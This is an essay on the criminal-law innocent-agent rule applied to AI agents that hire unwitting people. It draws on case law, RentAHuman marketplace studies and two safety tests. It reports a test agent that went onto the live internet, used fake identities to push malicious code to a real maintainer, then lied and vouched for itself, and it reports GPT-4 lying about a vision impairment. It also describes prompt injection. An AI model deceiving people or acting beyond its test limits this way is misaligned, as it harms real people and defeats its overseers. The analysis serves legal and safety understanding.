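# Who is the perpetrator when an AI agent recruits an unwitting human? The innocent-agent rule in criminal law

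## The innocent-agent rule and why an AI recruiter strains it

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to carry out the conduct of an offence, and who is not guilty of it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 chapter summary*, a digest of a criminal-law textbook for students, gives the example of a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb. The postman commits no crime, and courts treat the sender as the perpetrator, as if he had delivered the bomb himself. English judges were deciding similar cases this way in the sixteenth century, and Australian, American, German and international criminal law all have some version of the rule.

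The innocent-agent rule has become relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems can now hire people. A system with access to email, a payment card and an online marketplace for odd jobs can find a stranger, give him a plausible reason for an errand and pay him when he finishes. If the errand is a theft and the reason is false, the stranger is in much the same position as a postman who unknowingly delivers a bomb. A court can convict the bomber who used the postman, but it can't convict a piece of software, and there may be no guilty human behind the software.

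### Offences and the people who commit them

Most serious offences have two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) consists of the act, its circumstances and any result the offence requires. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind or carelessness that must go with it. In theft, the conduct element is taking someone else's property, and the fault element is dishonesty together with an intention to deprive the owner of it permanently. Someone who walks off with a stranger's umbrella, honestly thinking it is his own, is not a thief because the fault element is missing.

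Fault comes in grades. A person intends a result when he aims at it, and knows a fact when he is aware of it. Many courts also treat wilful blindness, where someone suspects a fact and deliberately does not check, as knowledge. Recklessness is a lesser grade. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many US states have followed, defines it as conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk (quoted in Capps, 2020, *Accomplice Liability*). Gross negligence is carelessness bad enough to deserve punishment, even if the person was unaware of the risk. For a strict liability offence, the prosecution need not prove fault for at least one part of the conduct element, so a driver who never noticed the speedometer is still guilty of speeding.

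The perpetrator, or principal, is the person the law treats as having committed the offence. An accessory, or accomplice, is guilty because they helped, encouraged or procured an offence that someone else committed. In an example from Capps, Alice pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while Alice keeps Violet distracted. Peter is the perpetrator and Alice is the accessory, and both are guilty of theft. English prosecutors can charge an accessory as a principal under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, so the label seldom changes which offence is recorded.

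The label does change what the prosecution must prove. To convict Alice as an accessory, it must prove that Peter committed theft, because her guilt derives from his. It must also prove Alice's own state of mind, and legal systems disagree about what that must be. Capps notes that Missouri requires the accessory to act with the purpose of promoting the crime, while Washington State requires only knowledge that her act will promote it.

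To procure conduct is to cause it, not merely to help with it. *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal Criminal Code for practitioners, gives the example of a passenger in a car. If the passenger plies the driver with drinks, he aids and abets the driver's offence of driving under the influence. If he slips alcohol into the driver's glass and the driver does not realise that he is drunk, the passenger procures the offence. The guide quotes the English scholar J. C. Smith, who says that procuring requires causation but no meeting of minds, whereas abetting and counselling require a meeting of minds but no causation. A person can therefore procure the conduct of someone who does not know what is happening.

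### *R v Michael* and the older poison cases

The leading illustration of the innocent-agent rule is *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840. A mother wanted her baby, who was boarded with a nurse, dead. She gave the nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and put the laudanum away. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder.

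Neither the nurse nor her son was guilty of any offence. The nurse had only stored the poison, and her son was too young to be criminally responsible and did not know what he was handling. But the nurse's son performed the act that killed and the mother intended to kill, so every part of the offence was present between them. According to the guide, the rule imputes the boy's act to the mother, so she is guilty as though she had given the dose herself.

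The mother was guilty of murder even though the woman she deceived never did what she asked, and the child who did act had no instructions from anyone. So, at least where the offence is killing, the perpetrator need not have chosen the person who carries it out, or ever have spoken to them.

One forerunner of *Michael* was *Saunders and Archer* (1575). Saunders put poison in an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate a little and passed the rest to their child. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

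A 1665 case, *Anonymous*, involved a longer chain. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) recounts that an estranged wife gave one daughter a powder, supposedly for the victim's cold, and another daughter administered it. The powder was poison. The wife was a "principal in the murder", while the daughters were "in no fault, they both being ignorant of the poison". The second intermediary did not change the wife's liability, but both intermediaries were human.

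Alldridge observes that in these early cases the intermediary was always innocent because of ignorance or infancy. Lawyers later added other grounds. England's Law Commission proposed replacing the rule with a statutory version. According to the summary held by NCJRS, a US criminal-justice library, this version covered an intermediary who was under ten, had a defence of insanity, or lacked the fault that the offence requires.

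### Why the rule exists

The common law needed a special rule to reach the seemingly obvious conclusion that the mother in *Michael* killed her baby, because it assumes that adults who know what they are doing are responsible for their own acts. Kadish, a law professor at Berkeley, set out the consequences of this assumption in a 1985 article that has shaped most later discussion. Capps restates Kadish's central principle, the doctrine of intervening causes, roughly like this. Suppose a person would count as having committed a crime only because his act led to a certain outcome. He did not commit the crime if the causal chain between the act and the outcome includes another agent's voluntary action.

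If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, he commits theft, because nothing between him and the wallet acts voluntarily. If Alice pays Peter to take it, the last step is Peter's own choice, which lawyers call an intervening act, so under the doctrine Alice does not commit the theft herself. To keep her from going free, the law holds her liable as an accessory to Peter's crime.

Capps rejects this two-track scheme. He holds that the only way to be guilty of a crime is to have committed it, and that Alice stole the wallet just as Peter did. But he calls the two-track scheme the standard view and says he knows of nobody else who has even considered his reading of the common law.

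English courts still apply the underlying principle. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered a man who had supplied an illegal drug to someone who took it and died. A free, deliberate and informed intervening act breaks the chain of causation, so the court held that a supplier could "never" be guilty of manslaughter where a fully informed and responsible adult chose to take the drug. The judges recognised exceptions to the general assumption of free choice, including youth, duress, deception and mistake.

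The case of Benjamin Field concerned how much a person must know for his act to be "informed". In 2019 a jury convicted Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher who had died after taking whisky and a sedative. The prosecution argued in part that Field gave him the whisky while secretly intending him to die. The trial judge's directions treated Farquhar's decision to drink as informed only if he knew of that intention. The Court of Appeal, in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), held that this was wrong and quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and Field's private hopes did not change the act. In December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, and confirmed that *Kennedy* remains good law.

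*Field* concerned a victim's own act rather than an intermediary's, but its distinction between not knowing another person's motive and not knowing what one is doing applies to intermediaries too. The daughters in the 1665 case did not know what they were doing, because they thought they were treating a cold.

The ordinary law of accessories cannot reach someone who acts through a deceived intermediary of that sort, because the intermediary commits no crime to which anyone could be an accessory. Lord Bingham, who delivered the opinion in *Kennedy*, concluded that the drug supplier could not be a secondary party because the user who died had committed no crime. The supplier was also not guilty of manslaughter as a principal, because the user knew what he was taking and his act broke the chain of causation. A deceived intermediary lacks that knowledge, so his act does not break the chain between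 the deceiver and the harm. Glanville Williams, the leading English criminal-law scholar of his generation, wrote that an apparent accessory may turn out to be the principal.

Alldridge's account of the rule's origin is less flattering. English law had a dogma, usually traced to *Vaux's Case* of 1591, that nobody could be an accessory without a convictable perpetrator. A procedural rule, which Parliament did not finally abolish until 1826, also required a court to have convicted the principal before anyone could indict the accessory. Judges in the founding cases therefore could not convict the poisoner as an accessory, and had to either convict her as a principal or let her go. Innocent agency developed so that they would not have to let her go, and Alldridge calls it "a card to be pulled from the sleeve of the prosecutor" when all else fails.

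He also doubts that the old cases needed the rule. Murder is what he calls a result-crime, meaning that its definition requires only that the defendant cause something. The mother in *Michael* intentionally caused her baby's death by handing over the laudanum, and one can say so without pretending that the little boy's act was hers. Theft, by contrast, is a conduct-crime, where the offence consists in doing a particular thing, and the intermediary is the one who does it.

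Alldridge's example is Fagin, the Dickens villain who sends small boys out to steal handkerchiefs. To call Fagin the thief, a court has to combine the boy's act with Fagin's state of mind, but Fagin may be asleep or thinking about something else when the boy steals. He also need not have had any particular handkerchief in mind. Alldridge thinks that convicting Fagin of stealing, when he got others to steal, violates the principle of legality, which allows the state to punish people only for what a criminal prohibition covers. He would instead convict Fagin as an accessory, by letting an accessory's guilt derive from a wrongful act whether or not a court can convict the person who did it. He notes that German law takes this broader approach.

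The objection has force, but it has not prevailed. Australia, for example, has since written the innocent-agent rule into its federal Criminal Code. The objection is also about the label, since Fagin and the mother in *Michael* are guilty on either analysis. Alldridge and the courts he criticises both assume that a human being somewhere up the chain has a guilty mind.

### What changes when the recruiter is an AI agent

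An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, payments and online marketplaces, with little supervision. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that, unlike earlier systems, can book a train ticket from Paris to London as well as find the best train. If the agent has a card number and a login for a freelance site such as Fiverr or Upwork, it can also message a person, assign them a physical task and pay them for it.

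Several people stand around such a system. The user gives the AI agent its task, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into service, and the developer is the company that built the model. The human whom the AI agent hires, persuades or deceives into doing something is the recruit. The vocabulary is unfortunately confusing at this point, because an "AI agent" does the recruiting, whereas the "innocent agent" of the old cases is the person on the receiving end. (Whether an AI agent might itself count as somebody's innocent agent is a further question.)

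Krook gives several reasons why present law cannot hold an AI agent guilty. The agent has no legal personality, since the law treats it as software or property. It also cannot act in the legal sense or have a guilty mind as the law now defines one. The first reason would be enough on its own. Companies are not human either, but statutes make them legal persons, so a prosecutor can charge a company and a court can fine it. Without that status, an AI agent could not be a defendant even if it planned and intended things as a person does.

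Krook compares an AI agent that organises a crime to the mastermind of a heist film, and says that English law would class the mastermind as an accessory. That is right for the film, where the safe-cracker knows he is robbing a bank, but not for a case where the recruit believes he is running an honest errand. A human mastermind who tricked such a recruit would be the perpetrator under the innocent-agent rule, and there would be no other offender for him to be an accessory to.

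In the old poison cases, the person who started the deception also wanted someone dead. Saunders poisoned the apple and meant to kill, and the mother in *Michael* lied about the medicine and meant her baby to die. Courts never had to ask whether the deceit and the fault might have different sources. With an AI agent, they can. The software may produce the false story, while the only human who set it to work never spoke to the recruit, never saw the message and perhaps never imagined that the software would send one. The innocent-agent rule makes a complete offence by combining one person's conduct with another's fault. Here the recruit's conduct is easy to find, but there may be no fault to combine with it.

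Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a phrase he takes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines whose behaviour their manufacturers cannot foresee. In criminal law, it means a case in which someone suffers a harm that would be a crime if one human had done it all, yet no court can convict anyone. Krook argues that neither the developer nor the user can be responsible, because neither can predict what an AI agent will do. But a person can be reckless without predicting the harm, if he sees a risk of it and carries on. A user who wants the crime committed is in an even worse position, however little he knows about how the software will carry it out. Krook's own proposals for reform include making users liable for recklessness. There may well be a gap, but its size depends on what particular people wanted, knew or suspected, which one can only judge on the facts of a case.

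### The storeroom case

The Australian guide gives a simple example of theft that doesn't involve AI. A tricks someone into fetching B's goods for him from a storeroom, and the dupe has no idea that anything is wrong. If A acted dishonestly and meant to deprive B of the goods without B's consent, A is guilty of theft as soon as the dupe picks them up.

The storeroom case is an invented variation on that example, with an AI agent between A and the dupe. A user asks an AI agent to obtain a piece of equipment. The agent finds a courier online, pays him 25 pounds to collect the equipment from a storeroom, and tells him in a message that it belongs to the user. The courier believes this and takes the equipment, which is worth 4,000 pounds and belongs to a stranger who has not agreed to part with it.

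The case has three versions. The message, the payment and the courier's belief are the same in all of them, and only the user's state of mind differs:

- In version A, the user wanted the equipment stolen.
- In version B, the user suspected that the AI agent might obtain it in this way.
- In version C, the user wanted a lawful purchase.

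## Reconstructing the chain: how AI agents have enlisted people

The courier in the storeroom case has the same message on his phone in all three versions, so nothing he could hand to the police would show whether the user wanted a theft or a lawful purchase. Before anyone can apply the innocent-agent rule, an investigator has to find out who gave the AI agent its goal, which steps it chose without instructions, and what the courier heard about the job. Several companies may hold the relevant records, and some of those records are easy to misread.

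The best public evidence of AI agents recruiting people comes from a marketplace where software can hire people and two safety tests whose organisers published parts of the logs.

### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and the example tasks on its home page are to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event". The courier's errand is similar to these tasks. Software can connect to the site through an API, an interface for programs, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

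Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 task postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, which had been posted over about two weeks. Each posting carried an account identifier, and the site's server set its first few characters according to how the poster logged in. Based on those characters, 204 postings came through the ordinary web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The last two channels are meant for software and together accounted for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

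That figure is not a count of 99 autonomous AI agents, because a person can write a posting and send it through the API, or approve every step that an AI model takes through MCP. It can also miss agents, because software that operates a web browser looks like a person to the server. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. In some API postings, the address for submitting results works only on the poster's own computer, so a human poster would have no reason to give it out. Signs like these are good evidence that a program sent the posting, but much weaker evidence about who thought of it, since a person may have written the program to send exactly that.

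Workers could see hardly any of this. The site had a field for the type of poster, and it read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from the software channels. Posters could also change their display names, and one account used three. A courier who honestly tells the police that a man named Daniel hired him has therefore told them very little about who did. (Not knowing that the employer is software is also different from not knowing that the errand is a theft, and it is the second kind of ignorance that matters most to his guilt.)

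To measure abuse, two coders independently judged whether each posting was relevant to security. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then sorted the suspect postings into six classes:

| Class of abuse | Postings |
|---|---|
| Checking facts or places for an unknown purpose | 12 |
| Creating accounts for fraud | 8 |
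| Manipulating social media | 5 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 |
| Getting round login codes | 1 |

These add up to 35, but the coders put two postings in two classes, so there may be fewer than 35 separate postings. Yet when Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the same data, they reported that the rules had correctly caught 51 abusive postings. The two figures conflict, and the abusive share is about 12% or about 17% depending on which is right, so it seems safest to say only that abuse was common enough to find easily. The pay figures also need care, because the median of 25 dollars covers all the postings, while the medians for the separate classes run from 1 dollar for following a social media account to 60 dollars an hour for impersonating someone in job interviews.

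The coders' category also includes tasks that aren't crimes. One posting, sent through MCP, asked someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Seven more asked workers to phone an organisation, in one example to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that workers see the immediate instruction but not its purpose, so a harmless errand and a harmful one can be worded the same way. We can't tell from their data how often workers carried out either kind, because 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no worker on record as having filled the place.

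Mehta and Deshkumar also distinguish several possibilities for who set the goal. A human fraudster may use the software channels to recruit at scale, and they found direct evidence of that. An AI agent may hire people in ways its user did not foresee. They found suggestive evidence of this, such as a coding assistant's account that was outsourcing software work. An outsider may also hijack the agent by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. They saw no example of this on the site, but the design allows it.

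Prompt injection would add a fourth version to the storeroom case. The user wants a lawful purchase, as in version C, but a thief has planted an instruction on a web page that the AI agent consults. Only the thief, not the user or the courier, intends the crime, and an investigator who looked no further than the user's request would not find him.

Later data on the platform are better in that the posters are no longer almost all labelled "human". YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that offered someone a task. Of these, 72 had a label linking the poster to an AI agent or bot, 676 had a human label and 31 were unclear. But the labels come from posters or from the platform, and YeckehZaare warns that they cannot show who designed or supervised a task. The 72 listings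 appeared under only 20 display names, and some names appeared with both kinds of label.

YeckehZaare mainly examined what workers must reveal to prove that they did the job. Of the tasks, 48.5% involved physical action, 37.1% required a photograph and 30.9% required some proof of the worker's identity. Physical action was more common in listings with an agent or bot label (75.0%) than in those with a human label (44.7%), though YeckehZaare treats the difference as unconfirmed, partly because so few posters account for it. These demands are a privacy problem for workers but useful to an investigator. If the courier had to photograph the equipment before he moved it, the picture might establish when the equipment was taken and whether the owner's name was on the door.

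Reconstruction gets harder when the AI agent divides the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to find out all it can about someone's daily routine. The AI agent breaks the job into small observations and gives each to a different stranger, none of whom learns what the others are doing. Police who started from any one worker would find a dull errand with an ordinary explanation. To connect the errands, they would need the AI agent's log or the account that paid for all of them. Mehta and Deshkumar did find a real posting that asked a worker to locate a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

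### The AI Security Institute incident

Researchers who study a marketplace from outside can't see the prompts and logs behind a posting. Such records are available, at least in part, for an incident in July 2026 because it happened during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, was running AI agents on cyber ranges. These are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data.

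According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, AI agents went outside the test and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, so the number of runs doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single AI agent.

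In that effort, the AI agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already come across in the test network's records, so the agent wrongly took the project for a way into its target. It could not add the code without approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

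To get his approval, the AI agent opened an account under an invented identity on GitHub, which hosted the project, and submitted the change as a repair. It also emailed developers under false names. A student in Texas examined the code, found it was malicious and publicly warned the maintainer. The AI agent then altered the code, denied everything, and used a second invented identity to vouch for the first. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point, in which it planned to delay the second account's comment so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The student later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with software, and that the replies had made him doubt his own findings. The maintainer refused the change.

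The maintainer was the intended recruit, although nobody offered him money or a job. If he had approved the code believing it was a repair, he would have been in the same position as the courier. Because he refused, any offence would be an attempt, which has its own rules. AISI's testers set the goal, which was to solve a simulated challenge. AISI says that nobody instructed the AI agent to deceive anyone.

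AISI's own decisions also contributed. It had deliberately given the AI agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, in order to see the most the models could do. In some runs the AI agents received the wrong prompt, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though similar behaviour also occurred in runs with the right one. AISI did not instruct them to leave real people alone, and it had not built monitoring for the test to watch them as they worked. It discovered the problem when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

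Observers disagree about how much weight these decisions should carry. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead stresses that AI agents keep choosing routes their operators have not authorised. These views are compatible because they concern different parts of the chain. AISI's decisions explain how the AI agent was able to reach the maintainer but not why it lied to him, and a prosecutor would have to establish both.

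AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, found no evidence of resulting harm, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't be certain when the AI agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a logged passage in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Even so, the agent seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

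In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later investigated how to interpret such passages. When a task runs long, an AI agent typically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary and continues from that. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added facts that each suggested the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet, and separately asked it whether the attack would be within the rules.

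After about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 facts added. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested this way showed a similar gap between answers and conduct.

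Mythos 5's justifications were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though any human who uses such an assistant might have one. All the arguments that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the work to go on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

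Nobody should therefore read an AI agent's log as they would read a suspect's diary. Suppose the log in the storeroom case contains the line "the equipment belongs to the user". The line would help explain the message to the courier, but it would not show that the AI agent had any basis for the claim or would have stopped if it had known the claim was false. Questioning the model afterwards does not solve the problem, since Mythos 5's answers were so inconsistent with its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify, but add that they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning.

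They also tested whether the July incident was a fluke, using 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. These rates are hard to compare because GPT-6 Astra usually noted in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved well. Still, the method could be useful in a criminal investigation. If the police have the original prompt and access to the same model, they can rerun the task with one instruction changed to see whether that instruction made the difference, which is impossible with a human suspect. But the reruns would only show how often the model behaves a certain way, which does not prove what happened on the day.

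All of this depends on someone keeping the material. The trade journalist Sean Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, and AISI had to combine automated scanning with expert reading to review them. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that counts evidence among the issues such incidents raise, notes that GitHub suspended the AI agent's account and worked with AISI to remove what it had left behind. Removing the posts protects the public, but they are also the best evidence of what the maintainer read, so someone has to copy them before they are removed.

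### The CAPTCHA test of 2023

Many people have heard of a much older episode, but the usual version of it gets the chain wrong. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and published an account of some safety tests. In one, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) begins its list of steps with GPT-4 going to TaskRabbit to find someone.

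The evaluators, a team called ARC Evals, later released a transcript with notes on who had written what. *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the sequence began with the researchers' prompt, which told the model to hire a human to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and the false name Mary Brown. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands by hand. The model wrote the job description, offered 20 dollars and chose a worker, who opened the account.

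When the model tried to log in to the new account, it encountered a CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted that step and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a picture of the puzzle, and he solved it. He asked about robots only when a second puzzle appeared. The model's reasoning, which no researcher had written, was that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. He accepted the excuse and sent an answer, but the puzzle expired before the model could use it.

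The model therefore invented the lie about eyesight, but the researchers supplied the plan to hire someone and the false name. The worker had opened the account and solved the first puzzle before he heard that lie, so it cannot have caused him to do either. The only thing he did because of it turned out to be useless. If opening the account had been a crime, a prosecutor would have been wrong to rely on the lie about eyesight. The researchers had devised the deception that came before his help, which was that he was working for a woman called Mary Brown.

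The test is now outdated as a measure of what AI can do, since the AI agent in the AISI incident opened its own accounts and invented identities without human help. But ARC Evals could correct the story only because it had kept a transcript that separated the model's words from the researchers', and investigators will rarely have such a clear record.

### The records and what they prove

In the storeroom case, the investigator would want the following records:

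- The user's prompts are the best evidence of who set the goal. A request to get the equipment "without the owner finding out" points to version A, and a request to buy one for under 4,000 pounds points to version C. Later messages count too. If the AI agent reported that it had found the equipment in a stranger's storeroom and the user replied "go ahead", the innocent first request would not help him much.
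- System instructions are the standing text that a developer or deployer gives the AI agent before any user's request arrives. They show whether a company allowed it to hire people or spend money without approval, and what it told the AI agent not to do.
- The AI agent's logs record its searches, messages and payments in order, and so help to show which steps it chose for itself. They may also be the only place where an instruction planted by an outsider turns up. The entries for actions deserve more trust than the passages of reasoning, and the investigator should check even those against records that other companies hold.
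- Messages to the courier prove what he heard and when. To count as a cause of the taking, the false story must have reached him before he took the equipment. The marketplace's copy can confirm that nothing is missing from his phone, but it takes the AI agent's log to show whether software or a person wrote the words.
- Payment records lead from the AI agent to whoever funded it, and they can connect recruits who have never heard of each other. The amount is relevant to what the courier suspected, since 25 pounds is a believable price for a collection and 2,500 would not be.
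- The marketplace's account data show how the poster logged in and whose identity, if anyone's, the site checked. They can establish that a posting came through a software channel, but not that the software was acting alone.
- Photographs, receipts and location data that the courier sent back can prove that he took the equipment, and sometimes what he could see when he did.
- Access settings and security alerts show who gave the AI agent its tools, who could have stopped it, and when anyone first had reason to. If the deployer received a warning about an earlier collection and left the AI agent running, the warning and its date belong in the file.

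## Deciding whether the recruited person is innocent

The police will usually find the courier first, because he went to the storeroom in person and the marketplace has his payment details. Whether he is an innocent agent or a thief depends on what he did and what he believed when he did it. If he knew that the equipment belonged to a stranger who had not agreed to part with it, he is an ordinary thief, even though software gave him the job. Krook notes that a court can convict a worker as a principal even where it could not convict whoever assigned the task.

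The courier's innocence can also matter to the case against someone further up the chain, though less in some countries than in others. According to the Attorney-General's Department, prosecutors relying on innocent agency under the Australian federal code must prove that the defendant procured the intermediary's conduct, but not that the intermediary was innocent.

### The errand and the offence

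The courier picked up another person's property and carried it off, which is the conduct element of theft. If the AI agent had asked him only to photograph the storeroom door, he would have performed no part of that conduct. He would not have attempted theft either, because English law requires an attempt to involve an act that is more than merely preparatory. But if the photograph helped somebody else steal the equipment, the courier could be an accessory.

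Deception can also remove part of the conduct element. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Adili Chibuike Ejike v Public Prosecutor* (2019) concerned a Nigerian man who had flown to Singapore with packages containing nearly two kilograms of methamphetamine in the lining of his suitcase. The offence required possession, and the court held that nobody legally possesses a thing without knowing that it is there. So if Adili did not know about the packages, he did not legally possess them and did not need an excuse.

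The next step is to ask what fault the offence requires. For a perpetrator, this depends on how the offence is defined. Theft requires dishonesty, for example, but speeding requires no fault.

An accessory must have knowledge to be guilty, even where the perpetrator can be guilty without it. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, said that an accessory "must at least know the essential matters which constitute that offence". The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) recounts that a builder sold a house for 250 pounds more than a regulation allowed and took the extra money in advance. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale were not guilty of aiding the builder's offence, because they did not know about the extra payment that made the sale a crime.

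A helper can therefore be innocent even when the person he helps is guilty. A driver who breaks the speed limit without noticing is guilty, but a passenger who told him to hurry is not an accessory unless he knew how fast they were going. Similarly, a recruit who waits outside the storeroom with a van, thinking that the client is collecting his own property, is not an accessory to the theft. The prosecution cannot succeed just by showing that the truth was obvious. *Jogee how OSA works*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that it is not enough that an accessory "must have known" the essential facts.

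### "It belongs to the client" and "it is legal"

If the AI agent falsely tells the courier that the equipment belongs to the client, and the courier believes it, he has made a mistake of fact. As he understands the facts, he is delivering the client's own property to him, so he is not dishonest. Under English law, his belief must be genuine but does not have to be reasonable. However, the less plausible the story, the harder it will be to persuade a jury that he believed it.

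Mistakes of law are different because they usually do not excuse the recruited person. Suppose an AI agent hires someone to sell prescription medicines from a market stall and assures him that this is legal. He knows what he is selling and that his customers have no prescriptions, so his only mistake is about whether the law forbids the sales. Lord Goddard made the same point about accessories in *Johnson v Youden*, saying that someone who helps while knowing all the facts is guilty even if he doesn't realise that they amount to an offence.

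Theft is an important exception. Under England's Theft Act 1968, a taker is not dishonest if he believes that he has a legal right to take the property, for himself or for a third person. Suppose the AI agent says that the equipment belongs to a stranger, but tells the courier that the client may legally seize it to cover an unpaid debt. If the courier believes this, he does not commit theft, even though the agent is wrong about the law. The fault element of theft refers to what the taker thinks his legal rights are, while the offence of selling medicines does not. Whether "the agent said it was legal" is an excuse therefore depends on the definition of the particular offence. Defendants may offer this excuse more often because AI agents can produce a fluent legal explanation for almost anything.

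### Wilful blindness

A recruit who did not know the truth can still be guilty. The most common route is wilful blindness.

In *Atwal v Massey* (1971), a thief left a stolen electric kettle by a gate, and Atwal collected it and paid him. Magistrates convicted Atwal of handling stolen goods because he "ought to have known" that the kettle was stolen. The Lord Chief Justice said that the case "reeked with suspicion", but the Divisional Court quashed the conviction. The magistrates should have asked whether Atwal knew of the theft, believed the kettle was stolen, or suspected it was and deliberately shut his eyes, rather than what a reasonable man would have realised.

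The leading American test for wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), a civil case in which a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court took the doctrine from criminal law and distinguished it from recklessness. It also rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, partly because that test required no active effort to stay ignorant. Under the Supreme Court's wording, a courier who simply fails to ask whose equipment it is has a better defence than one who writes "don't tell me whose it is".

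*Adili* contains the fullest analysis, and it draws heavily on English authority. The Singapore Court of Appeal first separates two ideas that lawyers often confuse. Sometimes a person's failure to look is evidence that he already knew. In the strict sense, though, a wilfully blind person does not know, and the law treats him as if he did because he arranged his own ignorance. The court set three conditions for this:

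- He had a clear and grounded suspicion of the specific fact.
- He had a reasonable way of checking, which would have led him to the truth.
- He deliberately did not check, because he wanted to avoid the legal consequences of knowing.

Adili's errand had many warning signs. A childhood friend had promised him between 200,000 and 300,000 naira, then worth roughly 1,300 to 2,000 dollars. Another friend told him two days before the flight that he was to deliver a suitcase in Singapore, and then gave him the suitcase, 4,900 dollars in cash and two false business cards. The suitcase was unlocked, and according to the prosecution, Adili never looked inside. The trial judge convicted him and imposed the mandatory death sentence.

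The appeal judges acquitted Adili because checking would not have revealed the drugs. A customs officer emptied the suitcase and felt along the lining but found nothing, and it took an X-ray and a blade to reveal the packages. Asking his friends would not have helped either, because they were determined to hide the truth from him. But the acquittal also partly reflects the prosecution's decision to accept that Adili did not actually know about the drugs, which meant the appeal court could not consider whether the circumstances showed that he did.

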